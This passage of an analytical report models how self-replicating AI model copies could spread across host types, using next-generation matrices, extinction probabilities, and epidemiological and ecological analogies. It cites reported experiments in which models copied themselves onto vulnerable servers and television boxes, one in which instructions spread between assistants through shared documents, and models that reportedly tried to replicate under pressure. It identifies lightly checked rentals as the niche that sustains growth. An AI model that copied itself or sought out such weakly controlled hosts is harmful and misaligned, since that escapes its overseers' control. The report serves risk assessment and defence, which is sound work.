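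Air and colleagues accept much of this. They say their targets lacked the defences of real systems, and that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. On visibility, they reply that AI companies routinely move large models and run servers for them, so their larger model, at 119 gigabytes, would not necessarily stand out. This reply is convincing for a company that handles model files every day, but much weaker for an office network where nobody uses them.

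The objections show that the measured rates are too high for defended hosts, but not by how much. If only one real machine in ten had a weakness like those in the worm experiment, the success rate would fall from 32 to 3.2 per cent, and a copy would need about 31 attempts to leave one successor, compared with three in the experiment. But in Palisade's test, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for an Anthropic model released in May 2025 to 81 per cent for one released in February 2026, so the figures in the table are probably too low for current models on the same targets.

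### Small models on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study at Anthropic involved much weaker hardware. Their group of 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. They tested spreading separately, on eight emulated Android machines in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence unaided.

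GLM-5.2 was far too large for the machines it reached, so it ran on an outside server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each machine. The trials do not show that the installed models could have continued without that server. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers call the test an upper bound on real-world success, because it made entry trivial, and say that models small enough for such devices are not yet capable enough. The researchers project that small models will become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

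The study also suggests that K may not stay fixed. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when a nine-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. An estimate based only on the first generation would have been too low.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis and saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post (Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found the results worrying despite the controlled conditions, because such a worm could improvise ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said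 that nobody yet knows how likely such spread is (Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

The most concrete objection is that copying is slow. At the speeds measured on the boxes, setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the larger Gemma4-26B, while conventional malware can start working within seconds. However, many copies would share the work of spreading. If every copy made another every 28 hours, none were lost and targets never ran out, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent working at the same speed would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices. Whether slow copies could approach the 25-day pace depends on how long they last.

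### How long copies last

No experiment has measured how long AI copies survive in the field. The nearest evidence comes from Mirai, a botnet that infected routers and cameras in 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers (NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). If the risk of removal was the same every day, the average infection lasted 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification.

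If a copy faces removal at a constant rate *r* and sets up new hosts one at a time, taking time *d* for each, it completes an average of 1/(e^(*rd*) − 1) set-ups before someone removes it. This average is a rough limit on the number of attempts. The table applies the formula to the estimated set-up times.

| Model and hours per set-up | Set-ups completed, 5.5-day average life | Set-ups completed, 10.4-day average life |
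|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 28 hours | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 51 hours | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemma4-26B, 71 hours | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma4-26B, 150 hours | 0.5 | 1.2 |

These numbers apply if every set-up works and finding the next target takes no time. Even then, a copy that needs 150 hours per set-up would leave only half a successor if providers quarantined infected customers. A copy that needs 28 hours would leave about one successor under quarantine and two without it, even if only 25 per cent of its set-ups worked.

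Splitting a model across 15 boxes makes survival harder. If losing any one box stopped the copy and nothing replaced that box, the copy would face 15 times the risk of removal. Even at the slower rate of removal, only about one such copy in 70 would last the 71 hours needed to finish a set-up.

On company servers, a copy would be more likely to run out of suitable targets than of time. Air and colleagues report that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Ten days is enough time for 240 to 480 replications in succession.

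Both survival figures come from older threats. An AI copy might be easier to spot than ordinary malware because it moves large files and keeps processors busy, or it might adapt when defenders respond. Researchers also have not counted how many reachable machines of each host type could run a model, or measured success against well-defended machines. It is also unclear how often systems would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, while another group found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under operational pressure.

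### When a few copies do most of the spreading

Each entry of K is an average, and a few copies may account for most of it. The best evidence comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), which studies the spread of instructions between AI assistants through shared documents, with no copying of weights. In its 12 simulations of 30 assistants each, 318 assistants picked up the instructions. Of these, 53 per cent passed them to no other assistant, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Lack of time only partly explains why so many passed nothing on, because 43 per cent of the assistants infected in roughly the first half of each run also infected no others.

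Epidemiologists describe such inequality with a dispersion parameter, *k*, estimated by fitting a negative binomial distribution to the number of successors. A small *k* means a few cases cause most of the spread. In the study, *k* was 0.79 over all models and 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, while GPT-5.6 Luna showed no excess inequality. Estimates of *k* for SARS and COVID-19 range from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

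The next table shows what this would mean for copies that leave an average of 1.2 successors on a single host type.

| Distribution of successors | Copies that leave none | Chance that a lineage from one copy dies out | Chance that all lineages from ten copies die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 30% | 69% | 2% |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 0.79 | 48% | 85% | 20% |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 0.37 | 59% | 91% | 38% |

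Unequal spreading leaves the spectral radius unchanged, but it makes a single escaped copy more likely to die out. It also makes the average harder to estimate. With *k* = 0.37 and 25 observed copies, an average of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with about 0.22 under a Poisson distribution. With an error of 0.45, 25 copies are too few to tell whether the true average is above or below one.

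Some of the inequality may come from lasting differences between hosts. In the study, each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents others read most in its run. If some machines are similarly well connected, they belong in a separate host type, and the dispersion parameter should cover only the variation within each type.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also uses a suitable method to estimate growth, based on assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still clean. These assistants infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. The estimates are rough because they rest on 19 to 30 early infections per model, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raises the highest estimate. The researchers also had to infer who infected whom from the order of events.

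### From generations to calendar time

The generation interval is the average time from the start of a copy to the start of the copies it makes. If every interval has the same length *T* and the population grows by a factor of ρ each generation, the population doubles every *T* × ln 2 / ln ρ. With ρ = 1.24, doubling takes 3.2 generations. The table combines measured or estimated set-up times with two invented growth factors.

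| Generation interval | Doubling time if ρ = 1.24 | Doubling time if ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes (average step in the four-country chain) | 2.9 hours | 54 minutes |
| 28 hours (fastest set-up on television boxes) | 3.8 days | 1.2 days |
| 51 hours | 6.8 days | 2.1 days |
| 150 hours (slowest set-up on television boxes) | 20 days | 6.3 days |

Zhou and Freeman expect doubling over days, which fits most of the rows for television boxes. But the interval includes more than set-up time, because a copy must also find a target, may fail several times first, and may wait before acting. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median interval was about ten time steps for every model, mainly because the simulation's schedule determined when assistants had work to do.

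Variation in the interval shortens the doubling time, because copies made early start making their own copies sooner. If intervals follow an exponential distribution with average *T*, the doubling time is 2.9*T* instead of 3.2*T* at ρ = 1.24, and 0.7*T* instead of *T* at ρ = 2.

When host types have different intervals, a single average can be misleading. The analyst should instead multiply each entry of K by e^(−*rT*), where *T* is the interval for that entry, and find the daily growth rate *r* at which the spectral radius of the adjusted matrix equals one. Suppose that in the running example a copy takes one day to make a new copy on a strict cloud, two days on a rental and ten days on an unmanaged device. Then *r* is 0.104 per day, and the population doubles every 6.7 days. Averaging the three intervals by the stable type mix gives 2.8 days and a doubling time of 9.1 days, which is too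 long because the ten-day interval on devices raises the average while most of the growth comes from rentals.

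## Finding a niche that grows while the average shrinks

The average number of new copies per existing copy, the most obvious summary of an estimated K, can be far below one in a population that is about to grow.

### A misleading average

Suppose 100 copies are running, with 90 on strict clouds, 5 on lightly checked rentals and 5 on unmanaged devices. Weighting the column totals of K by these shares gives 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 1.50 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.52, so the average copy leaves about half a successor. Multiplying by K each generation gives 122 copies in the eighth generation, whereas a fixed growth factor of 0.52 would give less than one.

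| Generation | Copies forecast from the average | Copies calculated with K | Share on rentals | Average successors per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 30% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 27.0 | 42.5 | 52% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 45.2 | 64% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 53.1 | 68% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 64.6 | 70% | 1.23 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 121.5 | 71% | 1.24 |

The average rises to the spectral radius, 1.24, as the population shifts towards rentals. With 5 per cent of copies on devices, the average is below one if strict clouds hold more than 44 per cent of them.

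An average below one does not by itself rule out growth, but if every column total is below one, no mix of copies can sustain it. Harrington, Cantrell and Lewis (2023), in *Next-generation matrices for marine metapopulations*, use the same kind of matrix for sea lice on salmon farms and note that the spectral radius always lies between the smallest and largest column totals. In the running example these are 0.45 and 1.50, so the bounds do not settle whether the copies can spread.

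A column total above one is weaker evidence, because the analyst also has to know where the new copies go. If a copy on some host type makes three new copies, but all of them land on hosts where copies leave no successors, that type has a column total of 3, yet the spread stops with those three copies.

### The diagonal-block theorem

A niche is a host type, or a small group of types, on which copies would keep multiplying even without the copies made elsewhere. To test a group, the analyst keeps only its rows and columns of K, which form a principal submatrix, or diagonal block. The group is a niche if this block's spectral radius is above one. For a single host type, the block is its diagonal entry in K.

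The central theorem is that if a matrix has no negative entries, the spectral radius of any diagonal block is at most that of the whole matrix. The theorem applies to K because its entries are expected numbers of copies, which cannot be negative.

To see why, start with one copy on a rental and count only the descendants whose ancestors all ran on rentals too. After *n* generations, their expected number is 1.20ⁿ. The remaining descendants can only add to this, so the whole population must grow by a factor of at least 1.20 per generation in the long run.

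The algebraic proof uses the same idea. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) sets the theorem as an exercise, with the hint to pad the block with zeros until it is as large as the original matrix K. Every entry of the padded matrix B is at most the matching entry of K. Since no entry is negative, the same is true of the powers Bⁿ and Kⁿ. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor of these powers, so ρ(B) ≤ ρ(K).

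If the host types are connected, a block that leaves any of them out has a strictly smaller spectral radius than the whole, as *Spectral influence in networks* (2023) states. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) gives a short proof by contradiction. If the two radii were equal, the block's matrix B and the full matrix K would multiply some vector of positive entries by the same factor. But B has zeros where K has positive numbers, so multiplying that vector by B gives a smaller entry in at least one place than multiplying it by K.

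The running example has seven possible blocks:

| Host types kept | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| Strict clouds | 0.30 |
| Unmanaged devices | 0.60 |
| Lightly checked rentals | 1.20 |
| Strict clouds and unmanaged devices | 0.62 |
| Strict clouds and lightly checked rentals | 1.22 |
| Lightly checked rentals and unmanaged devices | 1.22 |
| All three | 1.24 |

Every block that includes rentals is supercritical, and no other block is. One supercritical niche makes the whole system supercritical, however strict the controls are elsewhere. Removing strict clouds would eliminate 90 of the 100 copies in the opening example, but the long-run growth factor would only fall from 1.24 to 1.22. Perfect controls on both strict clouds and devices would still leave it at 1.20.

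### Searching for a niche

An analyst can search in three steps, beginning with the one that needs the least information:

1. Check each diagonal entry. Any entry above one identifies a niche.
2. Calculate the spectral radius of pairs and other small groups of types.
3. Calculate the spectral radius of the whole matrix.

The first step needs no transfer rates, which are likely to be the hardest entries to estimate. With ten host types, it uses 10 of the 100 entries, and if any of those 10 is above one, growth can sustain itself. Each entry is uncertain, so the analyst should test its whole plausible range. Rentals are a possible niche because their range, calculated earlier, is 0.40 to 3.0. If the range were 1.1 to 3.0, they would be a niche under every plausible value.

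The second step finds pairs of host types that can sustain growth together although neither could alone. Suppose that a copy on type 1 makes, on average, *a* copies on type 1 and *b* on type 2, and a copy on type 2 makes *c* on type 1 and *d* on type 2, with *a* and *d* both below one. A copy that arrives on type 2 starts a line there with an expected 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*) members, including itself. Each member sends an average of *c* copies back to type 1. A copy on type 1 therefore leads to an expected *a* + *bc*/(1 − *d*) copies on type 1, where the first term counts those it makes there directly and the second counts those that return through type 2. The pair is a niche if this total is above one, or equivalently if *bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

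Matsuoka (2026) gives this test in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* and applies it to AI agents. The example uses invented numbers and concerns agents that compromise other agents, not systems that copy their own weights. A compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 that are more isolated. A compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Both diagonal entries are below one, but 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is greater than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375, and the spectral radius is 1.092. With isolation and faster removal, the same system has a spectral radius of 0.381.

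Matsuoka writes that such a calculation reveals feedback that an average over all agents hides, which is true in general but not in this example. A networked agent compromises 1.15 others in total and an isolated agent compromises 1.00, so the average is at least one for any mix of agents. An analyst who looked only at the diagonal entries would miss the growth.

The third step is necessary because growth may depend on a loop through more than two types. Suppose a copy on type A makes two copies on type B, a copy on B makes two on type C, and a copy on C makes an average of 0.4 on A, with no other routes. The matrix for any one type or pair of types has a spectral radius of zero. But one trip around the loop multiplies the number of copies by 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the whole matrix has a spectral radius of 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17.

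An analyst who has a complete matrix can save time by starting with the third step. By the theorem, a subcritical matrix cannot contain a supercritical block, so if the whole matrix is subcritical, one calculation rules out every niche. Ten types have 1,023 possible blocks, and the analyst needs to examine them only if the whole matrix is supercritical and the aim is to find where the growth comes from.

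### Core groups in gonorrhoea

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with gonorrhoea. In the early 1970s, the prevailing view in the United States was that gonorrhoea was a problem for the whole population, and a programme that began in 1972 tested as many women as possible. In *Gonorrhea Transmission Dynamics and Control*, Hethcote and Yorke (1984) argued that a small core group of very sexually active people kept the disease going.

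Their chapter *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group* calculates this with rough, assumed values. Core members, about 2 per cent of the sexually active population, have a new partner every 5 days, and everyone else has one every 50 days. Infections last 25 days on average, and every new encounter with an uninfected person transmits the disease. So while almost everyone is uninfected, an infected core member infects 5 people on average, and any other infected person infects 0.5. Since one encounter in six is with a core member, the next-generation matrix is:

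| New infections among … | caused by one core member | caused by one other person |
|---|---|---|
| core members | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| everyone else | 4.17 | 0.42 |

A person chosen at random would infect only 0.59 others on average, because 50 people in 51 are outside the core. But core members account for one new gonorrhoea infection in six. Each infected core member infects 5 others on average, and each infected person outside the core infects 0.5, so the average new case leads to (1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 0.5 = 1.25 more. This is the spectral radius, and the disease persists because it is above 1.

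The core's own entry is 0.83, so the core is not a niche by the definition used here. The disease persists only if infection passes out of the core and back again, which an analyst who checked only the diagonal would miss. The core is still essential to this loop. Hethcote and Yorke imagine curing every core member at once and making them permanently immune. The remaining people would then each infect fewer than one other person, and gonorrhoea would die out.

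They also compared testing people at random with retesting patients several weeks after treatment. In their model, random testing prevents one case a year for every 5.8 people tested, while retesting prevents one for every 1.5 patients retested, because recently treated patients are more likely to belong to the core. The US programme had added retesting to its strategy in 1975.

### Source and sink habitats

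Ecologists make a related distinction between "source" and "sink" habitats. H. Ronald Pulliam argued in his 1988 paper *Sources, sinks, and population regulation* that populations in sinks persist only because animals keep arriving from sources (summarised in Hull, Morzillo and Liu, 2011, *Impact of a classic paper by H. Ronald Pulliam*). In the running example, strict clouds and unmanaged devices are sinks, because copies there would disappear if none arrived from rentals.

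Analysts borrowing the word "source" from this literature should distinguish its two meanings. According to Harrington and colleagues, Pulliam's sources were habitats whose populations could persist in isolation, which corresponds to a diagonal entry above one. Later ecologists also counted offspring that settle elsewhere, so they called a habitat a source if its column total was above one. Rentals are a source in both senses, but the gonorrhoea core, with a diagonal entry of 0.83 and a column total of 5, is a source only in the later sense.

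Harrington and colleagues applied the later definition to salmon farms in the Broughton Archipelago, in western Canada, where some farms were closing under an agreement between First Nations and the provincial government. The farms producing the most sea lice were also the best connected to other farms, and the closures had not yet included the largest sources. Without a matrix like this, a regulator could close many sites without preventing most of the spread.

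*Number of source patches required for population persistence in a source-sink metapopulation* proves that, in a model where individuals move between patches, a population needs a minimum number of source patches to establish itself. A patch may have more births than deaths and still lose too many individuals to other patches, which is why this result only seems to contradict the rule that one niche is enough.

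The same could happen with AI copies that move as well as multiply. Suppose that a copy on a rental makes a new one there every 10 days and faces a constant risk of removal that gives it an average life of 12 days. Its diagonal entry is 12/10 = 1.20. If each copy also leaves for another host type at an average rate of once per 30 days, the average stay falls to 1/(1/12 + 1/30) = 8.6 days, and a copy makes only 0.86 new ones on rentals before it is removed or leaves. Rentals would then be a niche only if enough copies returned, or if copies elsewhere made enough new ones there. The analyst should therefore account for departures before comparing a diagonal entry with 1.

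A source can also turn into a sink. *Long-term source-sink dynamics of an endangered predator* used 26 years of data on the snail kite, a bird of prey in the Everglades, and found that the roles of its habitats changed greatly after a new prey species invaded. A new model or a change in a provider's checks could alter K in the same way, so the search for niches needs repeating after either one.

### Niches that no copy reaches

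A niche matters only if copies can get to it. Suppose that copies on strict clouds and unmanaged devices could never make new ones on rentals, so that the two entries of 0.10 in the rentals' row became zero. The spectral radius of K would still be 1.20, because a copy that started on a rental could still found a growing population. But a population that started on strict clouds or unmanaged devices would stay there and die out, because the block of K for those two types has a spectral radius of 0.62.

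To check whether a niche is connected, the analyst can draw an arrow from one host type to another wherever K has a positive entry. The niche can contribute to growth if a path of arrows leads to it from a type where copies are already running, or if a person might start a copy there, although K does not include such arrivals.

Even a very small transfer rate can let copies reach the niche if enough copies escape. Before its line dies out, a copy on a strict cloud produces an expected total of 1.64 copies on strict clouds and devices, counting itself but not the descendants of copies on rentals. Each of these makes an average of 0.10 copies on rentals, for an expected 0.164 arrivals. If the two transfer rates into rentals were 0.001 instead of 0.10, the expected number of arrivals would be 0.0016. One escaped copy would then have little chance of reaching the niche, but a thousand would send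 an expected 1.6 copies there.

### The chance that one copy starts lasting growth

Even if a copy starts inside the niche, its line of descendants may die out. Harrington and colleagues caution that results about persistence may not hold once a model includes chance. In a supercritical branching process, the probability of extinction depends on where the first copy runs.

Let *q*ⱼ be the probability that a line started by one copy on host type *j* eventually dies out. The line dies out if the lines of all the founder's successors do. If the founder makes *N* copies on one host type, and a line starting there dies out with probability *q*, then all *N* lines die out with probability *q*ᴺ. Since *N* can vary, the probability that these lines all die out is the average of *q*ᴺ over the possible values of *N*.

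If *N* follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the average is

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *mq* + (*mq*)²/2! + (*mq*)³/3! + …) = e⁻ᵐ × e^(*mq*) = e^(−*m*(1 − *q*)).

The mean number of copies on type *i* made by a copy on type *j* is *K*ᵢⱼ. If the numbers for different types are independent, the averages multiply, which gives one equation for each starting type:

*q*ⱼ = exp[−*K*₁ⱼ(1 − *q*₁) − *K*₂ⱼ(1 − *q*₂) − *K*₃ⱼ(1 − *q*₃)].

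Aravinda, Kovchegov and colleagues (2024) give the same equations in *Gelation in Vector Multiplicative Coalescence and Extinction in Multi-Type Poisson Branching Processes*, with parents in the rows of the matrix instead of the columns. Setting every *q* to 1 always solves them. If the types are connected and the spectral radius is above one, there is also a solution with every *q* below 1, which gives the true extinction probabilities. *Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types* (2012) gives the rule for general offspring distributions, where the extinction probabilities are the smallest nonnegative solution of the corresponding equations.

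As with one host type, the analyst can find the smallest solution by starting every *q* at zero and applying the equations repeatedly. The results rise towards that solution and never pass it.

| Founder's host type | Founder makes no copies | Line eventually dies out | Line lasts | At least one of ten such lines lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cloud | 64% | 94% | 6% | 45% |
| Lightly checked rental | 22% | 62% | 38% | 99% |
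| Unmanaged device | 45% | 90% | 10% | 64% |

The result for rentals can be checked by hand. The three probabilities of lasting are about 0.058, 0.378 and 0.097, so *q* for rentals should be exp[−(0.20 × 0.058 + 1.20 × 0.378 + 0.10 × 0.097)] = 0.622, which matches the 62 per cent in the table.

A founder on a strict cloud has a 6 per cent chance of starting a lasting line, mostly because its descendants may reach a rental. On average it leads to 0.164 arrivals on rentals, each with a 38 per cent chance of starting a lasting line, and 0.164 × 0.38 is about 0.06. Host types outside the niche also help a line that starts inside it. If copies on rentals could make new ones only on rentals, a founder there would have a 31 per cent chance of starting a lasting line instead of 38.

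The 100 copies in the opening example average only 0.52 successors each, but the chance that all their lines die out is about 1 in 4,000 if the lines succeed or fail independently. Each line would be more likely to die out if a few copies did most of the spreading, and a countermeasure that worked on every host type could end many lines at once.

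## Bounding growth when transfers between platforms are poorly known

An analyst may know roughly how copies fare on each host type but have almost no evidence about the transfer rates between types. The spectral radius then has a range of possible values, and the most important question is whether that range includes 1.

### Exact bounds from the lowest and highest entries

Raising an entry of K never lowers its spectral radius, for the same reason that the spectral radius of a diagonal block cannot exceed that of the whole matrix. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* proves that if the host types are connected, raising any entry strictly raises the spectral radius.

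Suppose each entry can lie anywhere between a low and a high value, independently of the others. The spectral radius is then smallest when every entry is at its low value and largest when every entry is at its high value, so two calculations give its exact limits. Every value in between is possible. *An Overview of Polynomially Computable Characteristics of Special Interval Matrices* (Hladík, 2017) lists finding this range among the easy problems in a field where many are computationally hard.

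In the next table, strict clouds keep their own entry of 0.30 and unmanaged devices keep theirs of 0.60. Each of the six transfer rates can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

| Rentals' own entry | Spectral radius, all transfers 0 | Spectral radius, all transfers 0.3 | Can growth sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.05 | Unsettled |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.26 | Unsettled |
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.46 | Yes |

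In the running example, the value of 1.20 is enough to conclude that K is supercritical without measuring any transfers. The transfers still affect how fast the population grows, since it doubles every 3.8 generations at 1.20 and every 1.8 at 1.46.

If the rentals' own entry is 0.90, whether the population grows depends on the transfer rates. With the rates from the running example, the spectral radius would be 0.97. If all six rates were equal, the spectral radius would pass one when they reached about 0.14, near the middle of their range.

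These bounds can be too wide if the entries depend on the same unknown. For example, all nine entries of K might scale in proportion to the success rate of attempts to set up a copy, which the analyst might know only to within 25 per cent. The running example's spectral radius then lies between 0.93 and 1.55. Two calculations are still enough here, because a higher success rate raises every entry.

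The method fails when one unknown raises some entries and lowers others. Hladík warns that matrices with shared parameters are much harder to handle in general. For AI copies, this matters most when each copy makes a fixed number of new ones, because every new copy placed on another host type means one fewer on the original's own type.

### Cheaper bounds

An analyst who doesn't know every entry in the matrix may still know its column totals, because these require only counting each copy's successors, not finding out where they run. As noted earlier, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and largest column totals, and *Economic Networks* (2022) shows that it also lies between the smallest and largest row totals.

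In the running example, the row totals are 0.60, 1.40 and 0.75, which narrow the range from 0.45–1.50 to 0.60–1.40. The true value is 1.24, but neither set of totals is enough to show that it exceeds one.

Mathematicians have tightened the row bounds by also using the smallest entry of the matrix. *Characterizing High Schmidt Number Witnesses in Arbitrary Dimensions System* (2025), a physics paper, lists successive improvements by Ledermann, Ostrowski and Brauer. Ostrowski's formula gives 0.63 to 1.38 for the running example, hardly better than the row bounds. If any transfer rate might be zero, the smallest entry might be zero too, and the improvement disappears.

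Collatz–Wielandt ratios are more useful. The analyst picks any trial population with some copies on every host type, multiplies it by K, and divides the new number on each type by the old one. The spectral radius lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios. If the trial population has one copy on each type, the ratios are the row totals of K. Repeating this with the new population brings the bounds closer together.

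| Multiplications by K before taking ratios | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

After three multiplications, the number of copies on each host type grows by at least 5 per cent per generation, which proves K is supercritical. *Bounds for the spectral radius of nonnegative matrices* (2013) derives the bounds after one multiplication. It also shows that, if the types are connected, either bound is exact only when all the ratios are equal.

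A reviewer can also use the ratios to prove by hand, without calculating an eigenvalue, that growth cannot sustain itself, even when the entries are uncertain. *A matrix realization of spectral bounds of the spectral radius* (2017) states that if multiplying some all-positive vector by the matrix leaves each entry at most λ times its original value, the spectral radius is at most λ. Suppose the rentals' own entry is 0.90 and no transfer rate exceeds 0.1. If there are 100 copies on strict clouds, 400 on rentals and 200 on devices, and every transfer is at its maximum, the next generation has 90, 390 and 170. The largest ratio is 390/400 = 0.975, so every matrix in the range is subcritical.

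### When total output is known but destinations are not

Suppose the analyst knows that a copy on a strict cloud makes an average of 0.45 new copies, one on a rental makes 1.50 and one on an unmanaged device makes 0.80, but does not know where the new copies land. *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026) studies this problem for infectious diseases. Its matrix has parents in rows rather than columns, so its row sums correspond to the column totals here.

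They prove that the smallest and largest totals are the best possible bounds on the spectral radius if nothing else is known. The spectral radius would be 0.45 if every new copy landed on a strict cloud, whatever its parent's host type, and 1.50 if every new copy landed on a rental. Knowing the outputs exactly is therefore not enough to tell whether these copies can spread.

Epidemiologists can often narrow the range because contact is mutual. In total, children meet adults as often as adults meet children. Bizzotto and colleagues show that this raises the lower bound. With host shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, their formula would raise it from 0.45 to 0.57. An analyst of AI copies cannot use the tighter bound, because a copy on a rental can make one on a strict cloud without any copying in the other direction.

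We can learn more by assuming that a fraction *m* of new copies scatter over all hosts at random and the rest stay on their parent's host type. Strict clouds make up 90 per cent of hosts, and rentals and devices 5 per cent each, so scattered copies land in those proportions.

Epidemic models often make a similar split. *Modeling the impact of racial and ethnic disparities on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics* assigns a fraction of each person's contacts to their own group and distributes the rest in proportion to how many contacts each group has.

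Let *R*ᵢ be the output of a copy on type *i*, *s*ᵢ that type's share of hosts and *v*ᵢ its share of copies in the stable type mix. In the next generation, type *i* receives (1 − *m*)*R*ᵢ*v*ᵢ copies that stayed and *ms*ᵢ times the total output of the population. That total is ρ, because the shares *v*ᵢ add up to one. Setting the sum equal to ρ*v*ᵢ gives

*v*ᵢ = *ms*ᵢρ / (ρ − (1 − *m*)*R*ᵢ),

and for *m* above zero, ρ is the largest value at which these shares add up to one.

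| Fraction that scatters, *m* | Spectral radius | Share of copies on rentals in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 5% |

If every new copy scatters, the spectral radius is 0.52, the same as the misleading average for the 100 copies considered earlier. Here the average is the correct growth factor, because random scattering restores the 90-5-5 split in every generation.

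Growth falls below one when *m* reaches about 0.36. At that point, about 66 per cent of the new copies made on rentals stay there, including the few scattered copies that land on rentals. The rentals' own entry in K is then 0.66 × 1.50, or about 0.99, so rentals have just stopped being a niche. Copies returning from the other two types bring overall growth up to about one.

The result depends on copies scattering at random. Copies that chose their destinations could land on rentals much more often than 5 per cent of the time.

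### Why scattering lowers growth

The decline in the table follows from a theorem that the mathematician Samuel Karlin published in 1982. In the notation used here, the next-generation matrix is

K(*m*) = [(1 − *m*)I + *m*P]D.

D is the diagonal matrix of outputs, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every copy where it is. Each column of P gives the shares of scattered copies from one host type that go to each type, so it adds up to one. Karlin proved that, for any P that connects all the host types, the spectral radius falls strictly as *m* rises unless all the types have equal outputs.

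The spectral radius is the average output over the stable type mix. Without scattering, that mix concentrates on the host type with the highest output. Most copies are then on good hosts, so a copy that scatters usually ends up on a worse one.

Karlin was studying whether rare gene variants could survive in a population divided among several places. According to Altenberg (2011), in *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments*, Karlin had also unknowingly explained a pattern that Marcus Feldman and other geneticists kept finding in their models. They called it the reduction principle, because evolution near equilibrium favoured lower rates of migration, mutation and recombination. Steve Kirkland and colleagues rediscovered Karlin's theorem in 2006 and allowed for individuals lost while moving between places.

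Altenberg's *Resolvent Positive Linear Operators Exhibit the Reduction Phenomenon* (2011) extended it from separate places to continuous space and also showed that growth is a convex function of mixing, so each increase in mixing lowers growth by no more than an equal increase before it. In the table, raising *m* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the spectral radius by 0.28, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by 0.04. *Spectral Monotonicity of Perturbed Quasi-positive Matrices with Applications in Population Dynamics* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2019) gives two further proofs, one using the Collatz–Wielandt ratios.

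Gao and Dong (2019), in *Fast Diffusion Inhibits Disease Outbreaks*, apply the theorem to a disease whose carriers move between places. They prove that the reproduction number falls as infected people move more. If at least one place could sustain the disease alone, and thorough mixing would bring the reproduction number below one, then the number crosses one at exactly one rate of movement. If thorough mixing would not bring it below one, no rate of movement will.

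The copies in the example belong to the first case because so few hosts are rentals. If rentals made up more than about 51 per cent of hosts and devices still made up 5 per cent, the spectral radius would be above one even with complete scattering.

Higher transfer rates always raised growth in the first method because the transferred copies were additional. In Karlin's theorem, transferred copies are subtracted from those that would have stayed, so more transfer can lower growth. Suppose a copy on a rental in the original matrix makes 0.10 more copies on strict clouds. If it still makes 1.20 on rentals, the spectral radius rises from 1.24 to 1.25. If it makes 0.10 fewer on rentals, leaving 1.10, the spectral radius falls to 1.16.

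The right method therefore depends on what limits the number of new copies. If a copy has time for only six attempts, each attempt elsewhere means one fewer at home, so Karlin's model fits better. If a copy has plenty of time but has run out of rentals that will accept it, it gives up nothing by trying elsewhere, so the first method is appropriate.

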